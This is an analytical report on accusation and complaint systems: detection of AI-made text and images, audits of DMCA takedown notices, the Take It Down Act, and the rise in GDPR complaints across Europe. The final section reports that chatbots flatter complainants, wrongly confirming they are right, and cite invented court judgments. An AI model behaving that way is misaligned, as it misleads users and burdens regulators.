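People are worse still at recognising AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI, and were right 50–52% of the time. If half of the texts are AI-made, 51% accuracy means that readers flag AI texts only two percentage points more often than they flag human ones. Reports from such readers would be almost worthless as evidence. In another experiment that Dibia cites, people who use language models for writing every day did much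 better and could point to specific clues in the text.

### Checking a suspicion with software

Complainants who are unsure whether an image is AI-generated can ask an AI model. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models the portraits from their study, and by July 2026 the best had overtaken young adults at telling AI portraits from real ones. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol caught 87% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged one of the 66 real ones. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught every AI portrait but flagged 23% of the real ones. At these rates, in a feed with 5% AI content, about three-quarters of the OpenAI model's flags would be correct, compared with about a fifth of the Anthropic model's.

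Both models had an advantage because the fakes they judged were a year old. Tan and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested four earlier models on newer generators. The models never flagged a real photograph in 800 judgments, but on average they caught only 6% of the images from the hardest generator. An AI model's verdict cited in a complaint is therefore of little use to an agency unless it knows which model the complainant used and how well that model performs on that kind of image.

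Text detectors have a worse history. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Current products can do far better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1.5% for similar texts.

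The detectors are less reliable when a person writes a text and AI polishes it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the same two detectors on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Neither flagged any of the originals. After light editing by AI, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These flags correctly indicate AI involvement, but they don't establish a breach of Article 50, which has exceptions for standard editing and editorial responsibility. Fewer than 4% of AI rewrites were still detectable after being run through software that disguises AI text. A complainant who relies on a detector could therefore report an author who used AI only for light editing and miss one who deliberately disguised AI text.

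### Accusations of AI use

The essays in the 2023 experiment were clearly falsely accused, because the researchers knew that people had written them. Outside experiments, it is usually harder to establish whether a text was written by AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), drawing on earlier accounts, describes amateur detectives who accuse authors of using AI. The accusations fall disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and on newcomers who don't yet have a recognisable style.

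Some accusers may not mean the charge literally. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% suspected AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" simply as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others gave concrete evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist, and for a few books several reviewers did so independently. Dibia did not establish which books AI had written, but an agency could check concrete evidence, whereas it could not investigate a complaint that the prose is dull.

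An innocent person can find it very hard to disprove an accusation. For *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), Shen, Carrera and colleagues interviewed 17 people from a Chinese community that trades in commissioned drawings, where undisclosed AI use can ruin an artist's reputation. Members settle disputes with a livestreamed bet. The accuser chooses a subject, the artist draws it on camera, and other members vote on whether the artist used AI to make the original picture. The loser may have to pay two or three times the price of the commission.

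A livestream can show that an artist is able to draw, but not how she made an earlier picture. The accuser won every completed bet that the interviewees described. This is weak evidence of guilt, because only three of the 17 interviewees had been accused themselves, and Shen and colleagues warn that their sample may underrepresent artists who were cleared. Many of the other bets were cancelled. After one cancellation, the accused artist reported cyber-bullying to the police.

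## Audits of copyright takedown notices

Copyright owners have been sending takedown notices to American platforms under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) since 1998. A public archive called Lumen keeps copies of many of these notices, so researchers can check real accusations as well as staged ones. Other countries and many platforms have modeled their own notice-and-takedown systems on section 512.

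### How a notice removes content

A platform can be liable when its users infringe copyright. Section 512 protects it from damages if it promptly removes material after a valid notice and meets certain other conditions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a notice must include a signature and contact details, and identify the copyrighted work and the location of the alleged copy. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. Only the sender's claim to be acting for the copyright owner is made under penalty of perjury.

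Platforms don't have to comply with takedown notices, but one that ignores a valid notice loses its protection from copyright liability, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). One platform described rejecting a notice as "betting the company", even though it had a board to review difficult cases. Removing a lawful post is much safer for a platform, because terms of service usually limit what users can claim.

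The user usually learns of the removal afterwards. She can then send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that she believes the removal was a mistake. She must also give her name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform passes all this to her accuser. Unless the accuser sues, the platform should restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026) that the law doesn't compel platforms to restore it.

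If a platform takes down a candidate's video on a Monday and she objects the same day, the video will normally stay offline until at least the Monday two weeks later. John McCain's presidential campaign had this problem in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its advertisements shortly before the election.

As in the laboratory takedown game, few people object to takedowns. Only one of the companies and rightsholders that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices received none. Platforms said that users knew little about copyright and were afraid of being sued. One reported that allegedly abusive ex-husbands had sent takedown notices about their ex-wives' pictures to get the women's addresses from the counter-notices.

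### Why the penalty for false notices rarely bites

Section 512(f) makes people liable for damages if they "knowingly" misrepresent that material infringes copyright. The best-known test of this provision involved a 29-second home video that Stephanie Lenz posted in February 2007, showing her young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's *Let's Go Crazy*. Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had an assistant search YouTube for his songs every day. The assistant checked whether the song was the focus of each video, but his guidelines didn't mention fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. He put Lenz's video on a list of more than 200 for YouTube to remove.

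YouTube told Lenz about the removal on 5 June. She sent a counter-notice two days later, but Universal protested that she had left out the acknowledgement about perjury. After finding a lawyer who would work for free, she sent a second counter-notice on 27 June, and YouTube restored the video in mid-July.

Lenz sued, and in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But they need only believe in good faith that the use is unlawful, even if they are wrong, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *The Dancing Baby Grooves to Mixed Victory* (2015). The court also held that someone who has lost no money can sue for nominal damages. When it amended the ruling in March 2016, Lenz had been in litigation for more than eight years without a trial.

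The victim of a wrongful takedown notice therefore has to prove what the sender was thinking. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but the court found no evidence that Universal had suspected the video was probably fair use. This protects a careless sender better than one who suppressed their doubts. The federal court for the Southern District of New York also holds that senders aren't liable if they sincerely believe the material infringes.

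In September 2026, the digital-rights group EFF reported another defeat for targets of takedown notices in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*. WCAC, a local organisation, had sent notices against citizen journalists at Channel 781 who reused its footage. EFF argues that WCAC gave fair use only cursory thought and objected to the political use of its footage. It plans to appeal, and warns that if the ruling stands, considering fair use may become a formality.

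Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, describes another narrow reading of section 512(f), in which a court ruled that it covers false claims of infringement but not false claims of ownership. A false claim of ownership could in theory be perjury, but Goldman says no one has ever been prosecuted for it.

Suing over a false takedown notice may not be worth the cost, even for a victim who wins. She can mostly recover only what she can prove she lost, whereas a copyright owner can win a fixed sum without proving a loss. Loren (2011) observed that few people had brought such claims and that early rulings had weakened the provision that allows them. Goldman's *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (2026) lists many failed claims, but also a win at trial and a damages award against a defendant who didn't contest the case. Gross exaggeration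 by the accuser can help the victim's claim. Tushnet's *Allegations of copied instructions lead to finding of noninfringement* (2024) describes a company that claimed a rival had copied "all" of its works. The court found this false and let the rival's claim proceed.

In the inequality for false complaints, both the chance of punishment and its size are small. A sender outside the United States may face even less risk, because a judgment against it is hard to enforce.

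### An audit of 108 million requests

Urban and colleagues obtained the notices that Lumen had received between May and October 2013. The notices contained 108,331,663 requests, each typically to remove one link. The researchers and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand. They compared the work that the sender claimed to own with the material at the link. They also looked for missing information, signs of fair use and complaints unrelated to copyright. The reviewers followed a detailed handbook, and the researchers checked their consistency.

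In 4.2% of the requests, the material was clearly not the work that the sender had named. That suggests about 4.5 million such requests in the full set, with a margin of error from about 2 million to 7 million. Many mistakes came from software that matched keywords. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*. Another, meant to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, pointed to page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent".

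The reviewers found clear grounds for doubting 28.4% of the requests:

| Ground for doubt | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Work or alleged copy not properly identified | 15.4% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% |
| Complaint about something other than copyright | 2.3% |

A few requests had other defects, and some had more than one. Requests that raised these doubts may still have been valid. A remix may or may not be fair use, and a link to a page of search results may lead to a pirated film as well as to lawful material.

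The true error rate could be higher than the audit found. In about a quarter of cases, the material had disappeared before the reviewers could examine it, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google had also withheld from Lumen some of the notices it had rejected.

Professional agents, such as trade associations and specialist enforcement firms, sent 92% of the requests in this sample, mostly for the music, film and pornography industries. Over two-thirds of the targets were file-sharing or similar sites. The results therefore describe experienced senders who know what they own and search in places where piracy is common.

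### Worse results from individuals

Ordinary people who complain about AI content will probably have more in common with the people who send takedown requests to Google's image search. Urban and colleagues checked a separate sample of 1,732 of these requests. Individuals and small businesses sent most of them, and 70.2% of the sample raised serious doubts about their validity.

One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the requests in this sample. Most targeted forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, and none was a proper copyright complaint. Across all the Google services in the archive, she sent nearly a million requests in six months. She may have had a real grievance, but defamation law, unlike copyright law, gave her no quick way to get posts removed.

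Without Miller's requests, 36.8% were doubtful, still a higher share than among the professionals. About 15% of the remaining requests concerned something other than copyright or claimed a work that copyright might not protect. Some people wanted photographs of themselves removed for privacy, and one French theme park objected to an image because it showed outdated branding. Others complained about product photographs, typically on a competitor's site. Possible fair use accounted for 11.6% and doubtful ownership for 6.1%.

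An AI regulator should expect similar confusion. Someone angry about an insulting AI-made picture may report a missing label because there is a form for that. Miller also shows how much one determined person can distort the statistics. An agency that published only the total number of complaints could easily mistake a private feud for a widespread problem.

### The rightsholders' reply

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline (2016) call the study a policy piece presented as research. They point out that only about 77 of the 1,826 sampled requests named the wrong work, and that some of these were ambiguous because web pages change. They consider most of the other doubts technical or speculative. Google complied with 97.5% of requests overall, so it evidently found the material. They also argue that the study ignored the larger question of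 whether the law protects owners against an immense amount of piracy.

Their objection about scope is a good one. More than 99% of the requests in the main sample concerned Google Search, which only links to material on other sites. A search engine doesn't have to notify the owner of a page that it removes from its results, so the absence of counter-notices from the sample is weak evidence of whether users dare to object. The interviews are better evidence. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also criticises news reports that applied the figure of nearly 30% to all takedown requests. Google did help fund the study, but the researchers disclosed this and said no funder had influenced their methods or seen the results before publication.

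The compliance rate is weaker evidence, because a platform that would rather remove too much than risk a lawsuit will also comply with many invalid requests.

The precision of the professional notices would be about 96% if only the 4.2% counted as errors, and around 70% if every doubtful request were invalid. Both figures are far higher than the 8% to 24% calculated earlier for people trying to spot AI content in a feed. Copyright owners start with a list of their own works, while a viewer who suspects a deepfake usually has nothing to compare it with.

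Rightsholders also see the counter-notice as a loophole for pirates. One enforcement agent gave Urban and colleagues the example of a Ukrainian teenager who uploads a new film and falsely claims worldwide distribution rights. The studio then has to sue him within days, or the film goes back up. Like the takedown procedure, the counter-notice procedure can therefore reward false claims, because it restores content without any check of the evidence.

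The volume of notices helps explain why both senders and recipients rely on software. Google's search engine received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to an Infojustice post by one of the study's researchers. The cumulative total passed ten billion in late 2024. Some large platforms now act on most notices within minutes, but most of the companies interviewed for the study still had people read them.

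YouTube handles most copyright claims through Content ID, a separate system that compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners. YouTube counted more than 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won 60% of the disputes, or about 2.2 million. People presumably dispute the claims they think are wrong, so the undisputed claims were probably more accurate.

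### Deliberate abuse

Most of the errors found in the audit look like carelessness or confusion. In other cases, people have used takedowns to silence critics, harm competitors or extort money.

The simplest way to suppress criticism with a takedown notice is to claim copyright in the evidence it quotes. The campaign group Straight Pride UK sent a press statement to a blogger, Oliver Hotham, who quoted it in a critical post. As the law firm Finnegan recounts, the group then claimed that the post infringed its copyright, and the hosting company Automattic removed it. Automattic and Hotham sued under section 512(f) and won damages. In an earlier case, a court found that the voting-machine maker Diebold had used the law to suppress embarrassing material. Both victories were unusual, and Hotham had the support of a company with its own lawyers.

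A backdated copy is harder to detect. Someone who wants a news story to disappear copies it onto an obscure website, gives the copy an earlier date, and reports the real story as the infringement. In 2022, a researcher at Lumen identified more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use this trick, many of them against critical news articles. An audit like the one by Urban and colleagues could easily miss such a notice, because the claimed work and the targeted article match. To discover the fraud, a reviewer would have to establish which text came first. If section 512(f) doesn't cover false claims of ownership, the real author may not be able to use it against the sender.

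Competitors also have a motive to abuse takedown notices. In November 2023, Google sued two people who it believed lived in Vietnam. It accused them of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses in order to remove rival sellers from its search results. A seller that gets its listing back has still lost the customers who bought elsewhere in the meantime.

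Video creators are vulnerable to extortion because platforms close the accounts of repeat infringers. YouTube can close a creator's channel after three copyright "strikes". In 2019, it sued Christopher Brady, a Nebraska man it accused of sending false notices against *Minecraft* players and demanding money to withdraw them. He apologised and agreed to pay $25,000. Even a notice that would fail a legal challenge can frighten a creator into paying before the third strike.

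It is hard to say how common such schemes are. Among the 1,826 requests in the main sample, the reviewers noticed one apparently aimed at a competitor, but the sender's motive is rarely clear from the notice. The known cases also come disproportionately from victims who could afford to investigate or sue.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, the newest American law built on notice and takedown, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-made fakes. It became law in May 2025, and platforms had to comply with its removal rules from 19 May 2026. It isn't a transparency rule, because labelling a fake as AI-made doesn't make it lawful.

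The law covers most websites and apps that host users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A platform must remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies, or risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. A requirement to wait for a court would defeat the law's purpose, because an intimate image can spread widely in a few hours and restoring the victim's privacy afterwards is often impossible.

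The Act has weaker checks on false requests than the DMCA. According to the National Law Review, the person depicted must identify the image, briefly state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and give the platform enough information to contact them. The Act does not require a statement under penalty of perjury, and it has no counter-notice procedure or equivalent of section 512(f). It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

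Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being valid. If it expected a full penalty for every valid request it ignored, keeping the image up would cost it about $5,300 on average, while removing it would cost almost nothing. The regulator won't discover or punish every failure, but even a small risk of a penalty makes removal the cheaper choice.

Some false requests should be easy to reject if someone looks at the material. A video of a council meeting, for example, is clearly not an intimate image. Consent is much harder to judge. A former partner or a competitor could impersonate an adult performer and claim that a lawful video was published without permission, and nothing in the video would show whether the claim was true.

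The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules. Shortly before the rules took effect, it reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and other companies to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). In May it also warned 12 "nudify" websites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). The FTC's guidance to platforms, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests numbering each request so that victims can follow its progress.

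The FTC (2026) opened a website on the day enforcement began for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. It explained the process again in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). These complaints can reveal images that platforms wrongly left up, but not lawful images that they wrongly removed. Like the officials in Prendergast's model, platforms therefore have good reason to prefer errors that nobody reports, which here are wrongful removals.

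### Which AI labelling rules have the same weakness

Abuse pays most when a complaint has an effect before anyone has judged it. The AI Act's labelling rules work differently:

| | DMCA section 512 | Take It Down Act | Article 85 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effect of a complaint | Platform usually removes the material | Platform must remove the image within 48 hours | Authority takes the complaint into account |
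| Sworn statement by the complainant | Only about acting for the owner | None | None |
| Procedure for restoring content | Counter-notice, then 10–14 business days | None | None needed, because the complaint removes nothing |
| Specific penalty for lying | Damages under section 512(f) | None | None |

Article 85 has no better safeguards against false complaints than the Take It Down Act, but someone who files one under Article 85 gains much less. False complaints that a chatbot didn't identify itself or that an employer didn't disclose its hiring software also gain the complainant little, since there is no post to take down. False complaints in Texas fall in between, because a company may face demands for information but can keep operating while it answers.

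European complainants might try to get around Article 85 by reporting an unlabelled deepfake to a platform as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Recital 136 of the AI Act is meant to prevent this by stating that the duty to label AI content should not influence a platform's decision on whether particular content is illegal. A deepfake may still be illegal for another reason, such as defamation, and a cautious platform may remove it without examining the claim closely. However, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices.

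A 2024 California law on election deepfakes came closer to the American copyright model. It required large platforms to remove certain deceptive content within 72 hours of a report and to label other content. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that federal law barred it. Under a similar law elsewhere, the pre-election takedown imagined earlier could happen.

Platforms can create the same problem through their own rules. If a platform automatically labels a video "AI-generated" after a certain number of reports, a coordinated group can discredit a genuine video without getting it removed. A provisional label does less damage than removal because people can still watch the video and judge for themselves, but a false label may be almost as harmful to a journalist whose footage documents a crime.

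## Data protection records: backlogs and chatbot-written complaints

A data protection authority that receives a complaint under the GDPR must examine it, although the complaint, unlike a takedown notice, removes nothing by itself. Europe's national authorities have had this duty since May 2018, and their annual reports record how they have coped. The latest reports describe a sharp rise in complaints, which many officials attribute to chatbots.

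### What the GDPR requires of an authority

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to a data protection authority, normally for free, if they think someone has used their personal data unlawfully. Article 57 requires the authority to handle the complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate", and tell the complainant about its progress and outcome within a reasonable time.

The words "to the extent appropriate" let an authority decide how deeply to investigate. A letter may be enough if a shop ignored a customer's request for her data, while a complaint about a social network's advertising system may take years of work. But the authority can't drop a valid complaint just because it has more important things to do, whereas an authority acting under Article 85 of the AI Act probably can.

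Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone can report an unlabelled deepfake, but a GDPR complaint must concern the complainant's own data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission checks this first, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also checks that an infringement may have occurred and that it is the right authority to deal with the matter, but a complaint that passes these checks may still be wrong.

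Article 78 allows complainants to challenge an authority's decision in court, and to sue if the authority doesn't handle their complaint or doesn't update them for three months. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must review an authority's decision on a complaint in full, not just check that the authority looked into the matter.

Some complainants use this right. In Austria, court cases accusing the data protection authority of failing to act rose from 56 in 2024 to 108 in 2025, according to the law firm E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025* (2026). But a lawsuit takes far more money and effort than a complaint, so most people whose complaints go unanswered probably never sue.

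### Where a cross-border case stalls

Suppose a woman in Vienna complains that a social network with its European headquarters in Dublin won't delete her data. She can write to the Austrian authority in German, but under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead. The Austrian authority therefore forwards her complaint to the Irish authority and passes messages between the two. Since 2018, two-thirds of the cross-border complaints for which Ireland is responsible have come through another country's authority.

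Complaints can run into problems at the authority that first receives them. The group noyb, which specialises in bringing GDPR cases and is chaired by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, lists obstacles in national procedures in *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023). It says some authorities think they can "handle" a complaint by throwing it away, and those in France and Sweden don't treat complainants as parties to their own cases. In Poland, complainants had to travel to Warsaw to photograph their files.

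Once the complaint reaches Dublin, the Irish commission can try to settle it. If that fails, it investigates, and the complaint may have to wait for a larger inquiry into the same company or for a related lawsuit. The Story's *Data Protection Commission says 111 complaints that are at least five years* (2026) reports that 111 complaints from 2018 to 2020 were still open. The commission blamed most of its old cases on such inquiries and lawsuits and on the complexity of the issues.

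The company can then comment on the commission's provisional findings. In 2025, the commission issued 92 provisional decisions but only ten final ones. It must also send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute.

If the woman loses, the Austrian authority issues the rejection, so she can challenge it in an Austrian court. If she wins, the Irish commission issues a decision against the company, which can appeal in Ireland. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the group's legal work has led to €2 billion in fines, but authorities haven't yet collected many of them because of appeals.

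The best-known delay concerns the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States. By noyb's account, the Irish commission took more than ten years to reach a first decision, when it fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023. Schrems had to go to court against the commission three times during the case, and noyb estimates the litigation cost more than €10 million.

That case was exceptional, but ordinary cross-border cases also pile up. PPC Land (2026) reports that Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector dealt with 704 cross-border procedures in 2025 and closed 101 of them. It led only 18 of the 162 that began that year, so it could do little to speed up the others. New EU deadlines for cross-border cases will apply from April 2027.

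### What noyb's figures count

The most widely quoted figure about GDPR enforcement comes from noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which used European Data Protection Board statistics to calculate that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. The share ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, with Ireland at 0.26%.

The "cases" in this calculation include investigations that the authorities opened themselves as well as complaints, so the figure is not the success rate of complaints. It is an even worse measure of how many complaints were justified. If 200 people complain about the same cookie banner and the authority fines the website once, the fine rate is 0.5%, even if all 200 complaints were justified.

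National differences are also hard to interpret because authorities don't all count cases the same way. In Ireland, for example, a "case" can be a request for advice. The European authorities began a project in 2025 to make their statistics uniform. Until they finish, a fine rate may be low partly because an authority counts minor enquiries as cases.

noyb contrasts the 378 fines that Spain's authority issued in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of the country that year. But speed cameras and police patrols find the offence and record the evidence at the same time. A data protection complaint gives the authority only one side of the story. The comparison is a better argument for automated checks than for the claim that officials ignore complainants.

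According to the group's own files, by May 2023 authorities had not decided 85.9% of the more than 800 cases it had brought, and over 58% had been waiting for more than 18 months. Authorities had made a legal finding in only 3.9%. About 6% had ended in a settlement or withdrawal, and 3.4% had ended in some other way, for instance because the company had left the EU market.

These cases are not typical, because noyb deliberately targets large companies and disputed points of law. It also files complaints in batches, including one of 101 complaints about data transfers to the United States, so a single unresolved legal question can hold up dozens of cases. Some of the undecided cases were only a few months old.

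Ordinary complaints fare much better, at least in Ireland. The Story reports that only about 2.5% of the complaints received there before 2024 were still open. Most of those complainants got some kind of answer, though the figure doesn't show how long they waited or whether the answer was any good.

In its 2025 report, noyb counted 460 pending cases and 21 new complaints. If 85.9% of about 800 cases were undecided in 2023, roughly 690 were pending then, and the number has since fallen by about a third. Part of that drop may be cases that noyb withdrew or that authorities closed without a decision. The 460 may also include lawsuits, because noyb brings some cases directly to court.

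Both sets of noyb's figures support the criticism that enforcement is slow and rarely ends in a penalty, but they don't show how many complaints identified a real violation.

### Cases that end without a fine

Authorities reply that fines are often the wrong measure of success. Most people who complain about an unanswered request for their data want the data, and may lose interest in the case once the company hands it over. In 2025, the Irish commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints and reported amicable resolutions in 163 cases. It formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases that year, including purely domestic ones.

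Even a proven violation may not lead to a fine. In 2021, someone told Vodafone that it had added their email address to a stranger's account. Vodafone deleted the address only after a second request in 2023. The commission found a systemic failure and issued a reprimand, a formal finding that the company had broken the rules. Such a case would count as one without a fine in noyb's 1.3% figure.

The Court of Justice accepted this approach in *Land Hessen* (case C-768/21) in September 2024. An employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her. She confirmed in writing that she hadn't copied the data or passed it on, and promised not to do it again. The bank reported the breach to the data protection commissioner in Hesse but didn't tell the customer. When he found out and complained, the commissioner saw no need to act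 against the bank, so the customer sued to have it fined.

The court ruled that an authority doesn't have to impose a fine or use any other corrective power if doing so isn't appropriate, necessary or proportionate. In exceptional cases, the authority can take no action, for example if the company has already ended the violation and made sure it won't happen again. But it must still examine the complaint carefully, and any response must ensure that the GDPR is fully enforced.

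The ruling weakens the argument based on noyb's 1.3% figure, since many cases may properly end without a fine. It doesn't excuse the delays, because an authority has to investigate before it knows whether the problem has been solved.

When a company settles a complaint by deleting one person's data, other customers with the same problem gain nothing unless the authority notices the pattern. Thomas Fuchs, the head of Hamburg's authority, writes in HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026) that individual cases may be unexciting but often reveal systematic problems when added together. One company that kept mishandling its customers' requests for their data received a six-figure fine.

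### The rise since 2025

In 2025, complaints rose steeply in much of Europe. The Irish commission received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734. The new cases include requests for advice, although they are called complaints in the foreword to the commission's annual report and in many press reports. By the time of the annual report, 3,385 had gone on to the complaint-handling process, a rise of 27%.

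Other authorities also count differently. BlnBDI's *Zahl der Datenschutzeingaben um 50 Prozent gestiegen* (2026) gives a total for Berlin that leaves out December and consists mostly of requests for advice. BayLDA's *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) includes tips from people unaffected by the suspected violation in its Bavarian total. heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches* (2026) gives complaint figures for Hesse and Baden-Württemberg, and LfD Niedersachsen's *Datenschutzbeschwerden erreichen 2025 Rekordniveau* (2026) gives one for Lower Saxony. The table is therefore more useful for seeing each authority's growth than for comparing their workloads.

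| Authority | Received in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 16,160 cases | +45% | Data Protection Commission |
| Bavaria (private sector) | 9,746 submissions | +61% | PPC Land |
| Berlin | 8,436 submissions, January to November | about +50% | BlnBDI |
| Baden-Württemberg | 7,673 complaints | over +90% | heise online |
| Hesse | 6,070 complaints | +58% | heise online |
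| Austria | 5,300 complaints | +76% | E+H |
| Hamburg | over 4,200 complaints | just over +60% | HmbBfDI |
| Lower Saxony | 4,022 complaints | +70% | LfD Niedersachsen |

The most extreme change was at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees only the EU's own institutions. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPS received 2,725 complaints that it had no power to deal with, nearly five times the previous year's 555. Most of these were about companies, national authorities or international organisations. Admissible complaints rose from 108 to 133.

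The rise has continued in 2026. In May, an official from the Irish commission said contacts in the first months of the year were 60% above their 2024 level (Law Society of Ireland, *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*, 2026). That pace would produce about 17,700 cases in a full year. When the commission presented its annual report, it was already on course for more than 20,000 (Irish Examiner, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission*, 2026).

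Staff numbers have not kept up with complaints. Hesse's authority has had the same number of staff for years, and its commissioner expects longer waits. Bavaria's authority gained five posts, an increase of only 13%, for a total of 43. In Ireland, about a quarter of the commission's 295 employees deal directly with complaints.

A backlog can form even when an authority works faster. Ireland's data protection commission concluded 2,569 complaints in 2025, 9% more than the year before, but 1,691 of these had arrived in earlier years, so it finished only 878 of the year's new ones. Bavaria's authority handled simple cases quickly, closing 62% of its completed complaints within three months, but its backlog still grew sharply as difficult cases accumulated.

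### Are chatbots the cause?

The authorities have counted the submissions, but none has published how many a chatbot wrote. Officials infer AI use from the text. In Ireland, some people paste in a chatbot's whole answer along with the question they asked it. Bavaria's authority has received entire chat logs and letters with the blanks not filled in. Austrian officials look for great length and precise references to the GDPR, though a careful lawyer's complaint could have both.

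These signs are good evidence that many complainants use chatbots, but weaker evidence that those people would not have complained otherwise. Someone who would have written three angry paragraphs in 2023 may now send six polished pages about the same problem, which gives the authority more work without adding to the number of complaints.

Officials suggest that chatbots could increase the number of complaints by making them easier to write and by telling people that data protection authorities exist. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, says that AI has made her office more visible to people who ask who can help them. Bavaria's authority says that chatbots recommend the complaint procedure because it is free and easy to use. For someone who had never heard of the authority, learning that it exists probably matters more than help with writing the complaint.

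Fuchs, in Hamburg, writes that AI and the digitalisation of daily life explain the trend but not the sudden jump. He also blames companies that have replaced customer service with poor chatbots, so that people who want to close an account get standard replies and get nowhere. Complaints about social networks in Hamburg almost tripled. If he is right, some of the rise reflects more violations, not just easier complaining.

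Hesse's figures also suggest causes other than drafting. Complaints about credit bureaus rose from 503 to 1,613, accounting for roughly half of the total increase of about 2,200. Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, has its headquarters in Hesse. Chatbots may well have sent people with bad credit scores to the authority, but because chatbots help with every kind of complaint, their use alone doesn't explain why so much of the increase was in one sector.

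Brandenburg's smaller increase is even harder to explain. The state received nearly 1,600 complaints in 2025, up from 1,450, according to MLex's *Brandenburg data watchdog saw complaint numbers grow in 2025*. Complaints rose by about 10%, compared with roughly 50% in neighbouring Berlin, even though people in both places can use the same chatbots and Brandenburg's authority, LDA Brandenburg, also says that complainants use them.

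The timing of the increase fits a gradual spread of chatbots better than an immediate effect. According to ULD's *Datenschutzbericht für das Jahr 2025* (2026), submissions in Schleswig-Holstein barely changed in the first year after ChatGPT's release, from 1,334 in 2022 to 1,344 in 2023. They then rose to 1,628 in 2024 and 2,276 in 2025. Many other things also changed in those years and may have contributed to the rise.

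It is therefore reasonable to think that chatbots caused a substantial part of the rise, but nobody knows how much. An authority could find out more by asking complainants how they heard of it and whether they used AI. It would then have to compare the answers with what similar people did before the rise.

### More noise or better access

Officials say that some of the new complaints waste their time. Berlin's authority has received submissions that cited invented court judgments and legal literature. Officials also say that chatbots encourage people to complain by predicting that they will win. Fuchs writes that AI tends to tell users what they want to hear, and often wrongly confirms that they are in the right.

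The same tools help people who could not have written a formal complaint before, which Bavaria's authority considers a benefit in principle. In 2015, it was so short of interested citizens that it placed newspaper advertisements encouraging people to ask companies for their data. It found 31 participants, whose requests led it to check 188 organisations. Ten years later, it has almost 10,000 submissions and cannot keep up. The commissioner in Baden-Württemberg, Tobias Keber, sees the rise in his state as a sign of growing awareness rather than a cause for alarm.

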